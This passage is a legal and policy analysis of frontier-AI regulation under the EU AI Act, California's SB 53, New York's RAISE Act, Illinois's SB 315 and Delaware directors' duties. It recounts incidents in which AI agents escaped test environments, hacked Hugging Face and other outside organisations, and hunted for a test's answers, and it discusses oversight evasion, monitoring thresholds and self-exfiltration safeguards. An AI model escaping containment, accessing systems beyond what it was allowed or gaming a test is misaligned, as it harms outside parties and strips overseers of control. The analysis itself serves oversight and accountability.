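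A signatory has to write scenarios for this risk and test the model for relevant abilities, such as evading oversight, recognising a test, or copying itself. It also has to examine the model's tendencies, including resistance to changes in its goals. The signatory's security plan must treat the model as a possible insider threat. Samwald and colleagues list background checks on employees and isolated environments to stop a model from escaping with its own weights.

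The company turns this into thresholds. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has two levels for models that might undermine human control. A model reaches the first if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can no longer rule out a serious loss of control. Google's main response is automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning. At the second level, this monitoring may no longer be enough, and the framework mostly refers to research still under way.

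An inspector could check whether Google ran the tests and switched on the monitoring. She would have more trouble deciding whether Google set the threshold in the right place, because nobody knows which score on a test of stealth corresponds to a real danger. At the second level, there might be no tested safeguard to inspect. Under the code, a company must not proceed if it cannot make the risk acceptable, but the company itself is the first to judge whether it has done so.

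A threshold can also target the wrong kind of failure. In September 2026 Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The model had apparently misclassified the companies' systems as part of the test. A threshold for models that evade oversight might miss this model because it attacked outsiders by mistake, even though nobody was reliably directing it at the time. Purposive interpretation is supposed to close gaps of this sort.

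### The July incidents and the first enforcement

The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from a provider. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the evaluation can include access to source code. The Commission can then require the provider to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Ignoring a request or sending a misleading reply can lead to the same maximum fine as breaking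 the main duties.

In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice. It planned to continue them after August and use its formal powers only where dialogue is not enough. These meetings resemble the regulatory conversations that Black studied in British finance. They may well teach a company what "appropriate" means, but outsiders can't see what the company has learned or whether a competitor was told the same thing.

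Disclosures by two AI companies soon led the AI Office to act more formally. In July 2026, days before the powers took effect, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests.

In late August the Commission sent its first requests for information. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. Many of the questions were about copyright and training data. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55. According to Mondaq, the safety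 requests covered security, independent external testing, and monitoring after release.

On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of the Act's Scientific Panel to discuss the loss-of-control incidents, among other things. The panel's 60 independent experts advise the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks. The Commission lists Samwald, Bengio and Anderljung as members, so some of the people who wrote the code now advise on how to apply it. They know what its wording was meant to achieve, but they may be slower than newcomers to notice where it is failing.

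*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests because it considered the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient. On 6 November it asked them for more. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. She told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The five-day deadline runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a developer that monitors its agents badly gets more time to report.

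OpenAI had also failed to submit a required report about an earlier incident in May 2026, in which its models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software. Soares reports that the Commission has admitted this.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Nobody has yet paid a fine under Article 55.

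### Does the Act apply to a model in testing?

The incidents happened during tests, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but this phrase suggests a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and these companies had intended to keep their models inside.

The Commission has answered the question in at least two ways. It told Soares that providers must deal with systemic risks throughout a model's life, from the start of its main training run until its retirement. An official took a narrower view in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

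On the wider reading, a company that tests a powerful hacking model without proper isolation is in breach even if the model never escapes. On the narrower reading, the duty begins only once the model has escaped, when it is too late to take the precautions that would have contained it. The narrower reading would therefore make the law almost useless against an irreversible loss of control.

The Commission has a decent argument for the wider reading, because Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. But Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, which depends on somebody placing a product on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, say that current rules do not apply to testing and leave Europeans unprotected.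 The Commission rejects this, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express. An EU court may eventually have to decide.

The code is much clearer than the Act here. Signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agree to manage risks during development and to isolate their models. But if a court decided that the Act does not cover testing, those commitments would have no statutory backing, and Meta's complaint that the code goes beyond the Act would be right on an important point.

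### Too vague, too burdensome, or too friendly to companies?

Critics who find the code vague can point to its glossary. It defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, which gives an engineer almost no guidance. "State of the art" means going beyond best practice, and best practice is what the providers themselves accept as best, so the standard can fall if they all neglect a danger.

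But the code is precise about many other things, including deadlines, the hackers a company must withstand and the executive who must be separate from product development. It is vaguest about how much risk is acceptable, which is what experts understand least. Schuett and colleagues recommended roughly this division between precise and vague rules in 2024. A regulator could reasonably have accepted it then as a starting point, but the regulator needs to make the vague rules more specific as it reads more model reports.

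The rules burden companies that improve their models every few weeks, because a significant change can require a new assessment before release. But they apply to few companies, nearly all of which spend enormous amounts on training. Smaller providers can write less detailed reports, and a model that is no riskier than an earlier one needs less testing. The rules also burden the regulator, whose staff have to read long technical documents from companies that can employ many more specialists. The AI Office told Soares in July that it had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget.

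Access may be a bigger problem than staff. Before its powers took effect, the Commission struggled to get access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. A spokesperson promised in IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that the Commission would secure access from August if needed. US export controls then delayed the EU's testing for months, and an unnamed EU official told The New Indian Express that this could happen again. Article 92 gives the Commission a right of access that binds the company but not the US government.

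The complaint about company influence is the most serious of the three. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that providers still partly set the definitions the AI Office enforces, including what counts as safe and when they have tested enough. She proposes a public taxonomy that would help outsiders compare companies by making them disclose these choices without telling them what to choose. Hungary has suggested placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories, much as Schuett and colleagues did.

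Companies did not get everything they wanted in the final code. It requires outside evaluators and unredacted reports, and Meta refused to sign it. But companies kept the right to set the initial limit on acceptable risk. The AI Office can tell a company that its limit is wrong, but by early December 2026 it had not publicly done so.

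## California, New York and Illinois: companies bound to their own safety frameworks

The European Commission can, at least in principle, tell a company that it is accepting too much risk. Under laws in three US states, each large developer instead writes its own safety rules, and the state penalises it for breaking them. California passed the first of these laws, but it had originally considered something closer to the European duty.

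### Reasonable care, and the veto

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The bill came to cover models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cost at least $100 million in computing power.

Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. Before training a model, they would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely. Independent auditors would have checked each developer's compliance every year.

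Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law. After an accident, a jury asks what a careful person in the defendant's position would have done. Because SB 1047 would have applied this standard, a court could have found a company's safety protocol inadequate even if the company had followed it fully.

Opponents objected that developers could not predict what a jury would consider reasonable for such a new technology. They also worried about companies that release model weights, since anyone could modify a copy and use it to cause harm. Supporters answered that victims could already sue a careless developer for negligence, so the bill mainly described in advance what careful conduct would include.

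Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by whether they were used in risky settings, and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This is a fair criticism of any threshold based on computing power, but it fits poorly with his decision a year later to sign a law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

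### "Trust but verify"

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to recommend a different policy, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) recounts. They summed up their approach as "trust but verify" in the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025. Companies would decide how to manage the risks, because they know most about their own models, but would have to publish what they were doing so that others could check it.

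*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents disclosure laws as a response to an "evidence dilemma". A government that legislates too early may lock in policies that don't work, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Requiring companies to disclose information gives legislators evidence they can use in later laws.

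Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed this advice and dropped the duty of reasonable care. Its nonbinding findings still include the hope that developers will take "due care". An earlier draft would have required yearly audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. The final version doesn't require audits, but Wiener has predicted that the requirement could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

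Anthropic supported SB 53. It would have preferred a federal law, but said AI would not stop developing while Washington looked for a consensus (La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*). It also liked that the bill relied on disclosure instead of technical prescriptions. OpenAI opposed the bill. The state Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan's *CA SB53*, 2025), and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

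### How a company's own words bind it

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight.

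The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces, does not set a minimum for any of these. The framework has to describe how the company "approaches" each topic, so a company could apparently comply by explaining that it rarely uses outside assessors. What turns the document into a duty is the list of things the state can penalise:

- failing to publish or send a required document
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about following the framework
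- failing to report a critical safety incident
- failing to comply with the company's own framework

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to give outside testers 20 working days with any model that might help hackers. After a competitor announces a launch, the developer releases such a model when the testers have had only six days. The attorney general can ask a court to penalise the developer for breaking its own framework, even though no law requires outside testing. If the developer also states in the report published with the model that it followed the framework, that is probably a second violation. The developer can defend a false statement by showing that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but this defence doesn't apply to cutting the testing short.

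Now suppose a second developer with the same framework sees the same announcement. On 1 June it changes its promise from 20 days of testing to five. On 10 June it releases its model after six days of testing, and on 1 July it publishes the new framework, justifying the change on the grounds that its testers have become faster. SB 53 allows 30 days for publishing a change, so the developer has met the deadline. The public is no safer than in the first case, but there may be nothing to penalise.

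The attorney general could argue that the June release broke the old framework, which was still the one on the company's website. This is a good argument, since publishing a framework would mean little if a company could follow a version nobody else had seen. The statute doesn't settle the point, but a careful developer would avoid the dispute by publishing the change before the release. The justification for the change doesn't have to be convincing, although a dishonest one could count as a misleading statement.

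SB 53 penalises a company more readily for departing from its own safety framework or concealing information than for creating danger. A company that promises 20 days of testing takes a legal risk that a company promising "appropriate" testing does not, so its lawyers have a reason to remove numbers from the next version. The risk of embarrassment discourages this, because journalists and rival companies can compare the two versions. Whether that is enough to keep the numbers in depends on how many customers and investors care.

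A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the binding document. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Two months later, it dropped its promise to pause, which was in the voluntary policy. The ban on misleading statements still covers what a company tells the public about its voluntary policies, but openly abandoning a promise does not mislead anyone.

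The first public accusation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group read the framework as requiring safeguards at that level against misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI, which had written the passage and was the first to decide what it meant, replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended those safeguards for models that could also work alone for long periods.

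The penalties are small. SB 53 defines a large developer as one with annual revenue of more than $500 million, so even the smallest one earns the maximum penalty for one violation in less than a day. For a company with sales of $50 billion, California would have to prove 1,500 violations to match the largest fine the EU could impose for one. The penalty section covers only large developers, so a developer with less revenue faces no penalty under SB 53, though it must still report incidents and publish basic facts about its models. A start-up that had raised billions from investors and sold nothing could train a frontier model without risking a fine under this law.

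Employees may be the most useful check on developers. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to their managers. If such an employee shows that reporting contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A large developer must also have an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, which would make it hard for directors to claim they had not been told.

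### Three laws from one template

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to put senior staff in charge of compliance. Its penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She objected in a memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

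The amendments, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, replaced almost the whole text with California's. They removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut the penalties by 90%. Hochul had a point about specificity, since "unreasonable risk" leaves a great deal open. But the new text drops that standard without setting a more specific one for how safe a model must be.

Illinois followed with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as sharing a core template. The table compares GovBuddy's copy of the California statute with the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

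| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Training took more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | Same | Same |
| Named senior staff | None; the framework describes internal governance | Three contact persons, who need not be senior | Three contact persons; the auditor assesses whether the company has designated and empowered senior staff |
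| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after the developer has facts to reasonably believe that one occurred |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
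| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Starting date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |

Under all three laws, harm counts as catastrophic only if the model gave expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded human control. Some summaries differ from the statutes. For example, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives New York's maximum penalty as $1 million per violation and omits the higher maximum for later violations.

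New York's law could become the strictest of the three without new legislation. A framework there must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, which gives a judge a more specific standard to apply than California's wording does. The new office can also write regulations that require further reports, including information about what happened after an incident. The office is part of a department that already supervises banks and insurers, and the large developers pay for it. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement identifying its main owners, though the penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day. This falls short of the close supervision that Schuett and colleagues want, but it lets officials replace general requirements with specific ones as they learn.

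Illinois offers the clearest sign that this kind of duty has broad support. The state Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 (*Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements*, 2026), and the House reportedly passed it by 110 to 0. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) classifies the bill as broadly bipartisan, whereas only Democrats sponsored California's. When Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July 2026, he said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation (Daily Herald).

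Legislators could agree so easily partly because they only had to decide whether companies should keep their word, not how much risk is acceptable. The leading developers are also based elsewhere, mostly in California, so few employers in Illinois had much to lose. The votes are good evidence that legislators support disclosure and audits, but weaker evidence that they would vote to stop a release.

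### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, which also prompted the EU's requests for information. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that about 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets.

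Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 didn't cover this incident, although it looks like the kind of event the law was meant for. The reason is the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts, but the damage would have had to exceed $1 billion. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether it was designed to provoke such deception.

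The vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack more easily. It would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own, without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. Wiener now says narrowing the law was a mistake.

If OpenAI failed to provide isolation or monitoring that its framework promised, the attorney general could penalise it for breaking the framework, even if the incident falls outside the narrow definition of a reportable one. According to press reports, however, the case he filed on 16 November rests on other grounds. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* lists public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices in any industry.

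The choice makes sense, because SB 53 lets the attorney general seek only a fine. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and to give up any profits from the alleged violations. He is also asking for fines of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. The complaint mentions more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. If the court counted each incident as one violation by both defendants, the fines would total about $400,000, less than a single maximum penalty under SB 53. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum.

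OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. That is partly fair, since Anthropic and Google have disclosed similar incidents, but it does not address Bonta's other allegation, that the company misled the public. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged the 80 incidents to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta's office also said the company had not answered detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If the court accepts the figures, the public learned of more incidents through this one investigation than through the disclosures SB 53 was supposed to encourage.

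Outsiders cannot yet tell how many critical incidents developers have reported under SB 53. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and National Law Review expects the first anonymised summary by 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services at first had no official reporting system and gave companies contact details instead, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

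In their Carnegie report, Singer and colleagues consider the law a critical first step that should not be the last. They want California to strengthen the organisations that test models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. They also identify choices that officials still have to make, such as how detailed a framework must be. Several of the people behind the report have inside knowledge of the law, which is both a strength and a weakness. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the group that proposed "trust but verify" and now works at Anthropic, while Michael Chen has joined the Office of Emergency Services.

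### Fair notice and free speech

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a law to give people fair notice of what it forbids. SB 53 has many phrases that careful lawyers could read differently, such as a "material" risk, or a model that a company uses "extensively" internally. Mondaq warns companies that the law doesn't define "discover", even though the 15-day reporting period starts when a company discovers an incident. Suppose an engineer notices a strange log on Monday, the security team identifies an escaped agent ten days later, and the lawyers conclude a week after that that it was a critical incident. The report is already overdue if discovery happened on Monday, but not due for two more weeks if it happened when the lawyers reached their conclusion. New York and Illinois reduced the problem by starting the period when the developer has facts that would support a reasonable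 belief that an incident occurred.

A vagueness challenge to the whole law would probably fail, because American courts accept more vagueness in business regulation with civil penalties than in criminal law. The argument would be more useful to a company defending itself in one close case. A developer would struggle to argue that its own framework was too vague to follow, since it chose the words. But judges are often reluctant to impose a penalty when the text supports an innocent reading, which gives companies another reason to write their frameworks loosely. California's legislature tried to counter this reluctance by instructing courts to read the statute liberally in light of its purposes, much as the EU code instructs its signatories.

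The First Amendment is the more serious threat because it limits a state's power to compel companies to speak as well as to silence them. States can generally make a business publish plain facts about its products, such as ingredients. But in 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against two of the state's disclosure laws. One required online services to assess the risks their products posed to children, and the other required social media companies to report how they handled content such as hate speech and misinformation.

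A developer could argue that a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments is also an opinion on a disputed subject. The argument would fail for a model's release date or the languages it supports, but it might succeed for an estimate of whether the model could escape control. California could reasonably answer that the earlier laws dealt with lawful speech that somebody might consider harmful, whereas SB 53 deals with weapons, crimes and loss of control. This answer is strongest for agents that break into computers and weaker for a model that explains how to make a weapon, because the dangerous product is itself text. The law does exclude information that people could easily find elsewhere, which helps California's case.

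### Auditors without a standard

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require outside audits of a company's compliance, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on what the auditor finds.

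The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Bank auditors have detailed standards developed over many decades, but nobody has yet agreed on an equivalent for AI safety frameworks. An auditor can check dates to verify a promise of 20 days of outside testing, but she has to decide for herself what a promise of "robust" safeguards means. Two auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same company, and a developer would prefer to hire the more lenient one.

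The statute gives auditors access to unredacted documents and whatever else they reasonably need. But for security reasons the company may make them work on its premises and restrict their notes, and a complicated audit is hard to do from memory. The company can redact both the public version of the report and the copies it must give the state. Illinois officials may therefore see less than the EU's AI Office, which gets complete copies of its signatories' frameworks.

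The audit will mainly show whether a company has followed its framework, and a company could fully comply with a weak one. The most promising requirement is that the auditor assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has designated senior staff to carry out the framework and given them the power to do so. This comes closest to the British idea of a responsible manager. An auditor might report that the head of safety had objected to three releases and could not delay any of them. Illinois imposes no penalty on that executive or her boss, but the company would have difficulty explaining the finding to investors.

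California may be starting to fill the gap in standards. According to *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* in the newsletter AI Central, Governor Newsom signed two bills in September 2026 that created the first state framework for independent AI audits. The auditing industry would now have to grow by 2028, two years sooner than California's committee once thought realistic.

### Can Washington override the states?

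Congress can override state law, and some of its members have tried to do so for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to curb state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to list those it found too burdensome, and it threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws.

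An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The Justice Department would have to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or with existing federal law, and there is no federal statute on frontier models. The department could argue that California is in effect regulating the whole country's AI industry and so interfering with interstate trade. That argument became harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork even though it mostly affected farmers in other states. The threat to funding may be more effective than the lawsuits, since a legislature can decide that a new AI bill isn't worth losing the money, but the threat did not stop New York or Illinois.

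Wiener said it was "absurd" to tell states not to regulate AI while doing nothing in Washington, but he also thought his law would make a good national standard. All three statutes make provision for federal rules. In California and New York, officials can let a developer follow federal incident reporting rules instead of the state's if the federal rules are at least about as strict. Illinois would let a developer comply with federal rules instead of its whole act, but only if those rules also required equivalent audits.

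### Too much law or too little?

So far the three laws cover nearly the same things, so a developer can publish one framework for all of them. The remaining differences are a nuisance at most. After a serious incident, a company would have to notify four offices in three states under two different deadlines, but it could meet the shorter deadline everywhere. Companies complain that fifty states could each write a different AI law. That complaint would be much stronger if a fourth state defined catastrophic risk differently or required tests that another state prohibited.

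AI Central makes the better objection that the largest laboratories can easily afford audits and compliance departments, while their smaller competitors can't. The three laws mostly avoid this problem with the revenue threshold, but they therefore assume that a company with little revenue is not very dangerous, even though a model's ability to help build a weapon doesn't depend on its sales.

Safety advocates object that the companies still set the standard. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, argues that developers largely decide for themselves how to test a model and what makes it safe enough to release, and that voluntary practices cannot replace public regulation. SB 53 made the framework compulsory but left those decisions to the developers. Defenders of this approach usually reply that nobody knows enough to write better rules.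 American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

That reply was stronger in 2025 than it is now. Legislators did not need to understand much about AI, or decide how safe a model must be, to require a report whenever a model breaks into another company's computers. The attack on Hugging Face showed that they should have required one. Setting a limit on acceptable risk is much harder, and waiting for more evidence before doing so is still defensible, provided that the laws produce that evidence.

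In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). AI Central suspects that the companies whose engineering failed are now writing the remedies, and notes that the proposals include little on how to isolate a dangerous model during a test. The suspicion is reasonable, but a legislature can accept a company's support for stricter reporting without adopting its draft.

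The three legislators whose laws had just made companies' voluntary promises binding do not seem to think those laws are enough. In September Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois asked the leading companies to negotiate a voluntary joint agreement on the pace of development, with independent verification (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)). They said they were not proposing it as a substitute for government action, and that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

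### Congress after the midterms

In September 2026, senators were drafting a federal bill that would impose a duty similar to the one California gave up. According to AI Central, the bill would require frontier developers to design their products to minimise catastrophic risks and submit to federal assessments. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced. Democrats will control both houses of the new Congress after winning the November elections, but they will need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

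His administration has wanted a federal law mainly to replace the states' laws, so the obvious bargain would give companies a single national standard in return for stricter duties than any state has imposed. A poor version would replace Illinois's audits with another duty to publish. Illinois's condition that federal rules include equivalent audits would not prevent this, because a state cannot set terms for Congress.

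## Directors' duties at AI companies: ordinary law, OpenAI and Anthropic

Company law already requires directors of AI companies to act with care and loyalty, whatever Congress decides. The board hires and dismisses the chief executive and has final authority over the company's biggest decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, but both are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law defines their directors' duties.

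The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide. *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026) quotes a 1985 Delaware judgment requiring directors to consider all material information reasonably available to them. In that case, the directors approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting without reading the agreement. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith and put the company's interests before their own, so a director may not steer a data-centre contract to a firm she secretly owns.

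Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, on adequate information and without a conflict of interest. Courts defer to directors because judges are not experts in running companies and shareholders generally want boards to take some risks. Suppose an AI company's safety team tells the board that a new model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the head of research says the risk is negligible, and the board votes for release after a day of discussion. A judge would ask how the directors reached the decision, but probably not whether 1% was too high. The rule protects caution equally, so if the board instead delayed the model for a year, a shareholder who lost money would have little chance of winning a lawsuit.

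### Ice cream and the duty of oversight

Many dangers inside a company never come to a board vote because nobody tells the directors about them. Delaware's courts address this with a duty of oversight, known as Caremark after a 1996 case about a health-care company whose employees had broken the law. Directors must try in good faith to set up a system for bringing important problems to their attention, and must then monitor the reports they receive. They are liable only if they "utterly" failed to set one up or "consciously" failed to monitor it. Such claims rarely succeed. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) repeats a well-known description of Caremark as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

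Jack Marchand, a shareholder in Blue Bell Creameries, got further than most claimants. Blue Bell was a private company that sold only ice cream. In early 2015 some of it carried listeria, a bacterium that can cause fatal infections, and three people died. Blue Bell recalled all its products, stopped production at every plant and laid off over a third of its workforce, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*.

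Marchand sued the directors on the company's behalf. According to VanHofwegen's *Marchand v. Barnhill*, managers had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak. The reports apparently never reached the board, and its minutes did not mention them. A lower court dismissed the case, but the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously revived it in June 2019, as Atkins and Lockwood recount in *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*.

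The directors had pointed out that Blue Bell had sanitation managers and that government inspectors visited its plants. The court answered that neither gave the board itself a way to learn about food safety. The board had no committee for it, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to pass on bad news, although food safety was "mission critical" for a company with a single product. The ruling let the lawsuit continue without finding anyone liable, and the parties later settled for $60 million.

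### A board that ignores catastrophic risk

An AI company's directors might see only revenue figures and release dates, while nobody tells them that engineers have recorded twelve tests in which a model evaded its monitors. That situation would be close to the one in Blue Bell. According to JD Supra, the Marchand opinion suggests that a court may infer a breach when regular board reports contain nothing about an "intrinsically critical" compliance issue, especially one of public safety. But the directors could easily protect themselves by setting up a safety committee, asking for a quarterly report and recording in the minutes that they had discussed it.

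If that report described the twelve tests and the directors did nothing, a shareholder could argue that they had consciously ignored clear warnings, which lawyers call "red flags". If they asked management to investigate and accepted a superficial answer, the shareholder would probably lose, because a weak response is not bad faith. If they discussed the tests thoroughly and released the model anyway, the business judgment rule would protect them. A board may therefore be safer in court if it knowingly takes a large risk than if it never asks about a small one.

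Delaware judges are also reluctant to apply the oversight duty when a company has taken a risk without breaking the law. In 2009 a judge dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors should have noticed the danger in its subprime mortgages. The SolarWinds case is a closer comparison. Russian hackers inserted malicious code into the firm's software, which thousands of customers installed. In 2022 a judge accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical for such a business but dismissed the claim, partly because the directors had not let the company break any law. Petrin notes that nobody has yet tested the oversight duty on AI.

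The duty is also poorly suited to catastrophic risk because directors owe it to the company. Marchand could sue because the outbreak had cost Blue Bell money, and he recovered nothing for the families of the people who died.

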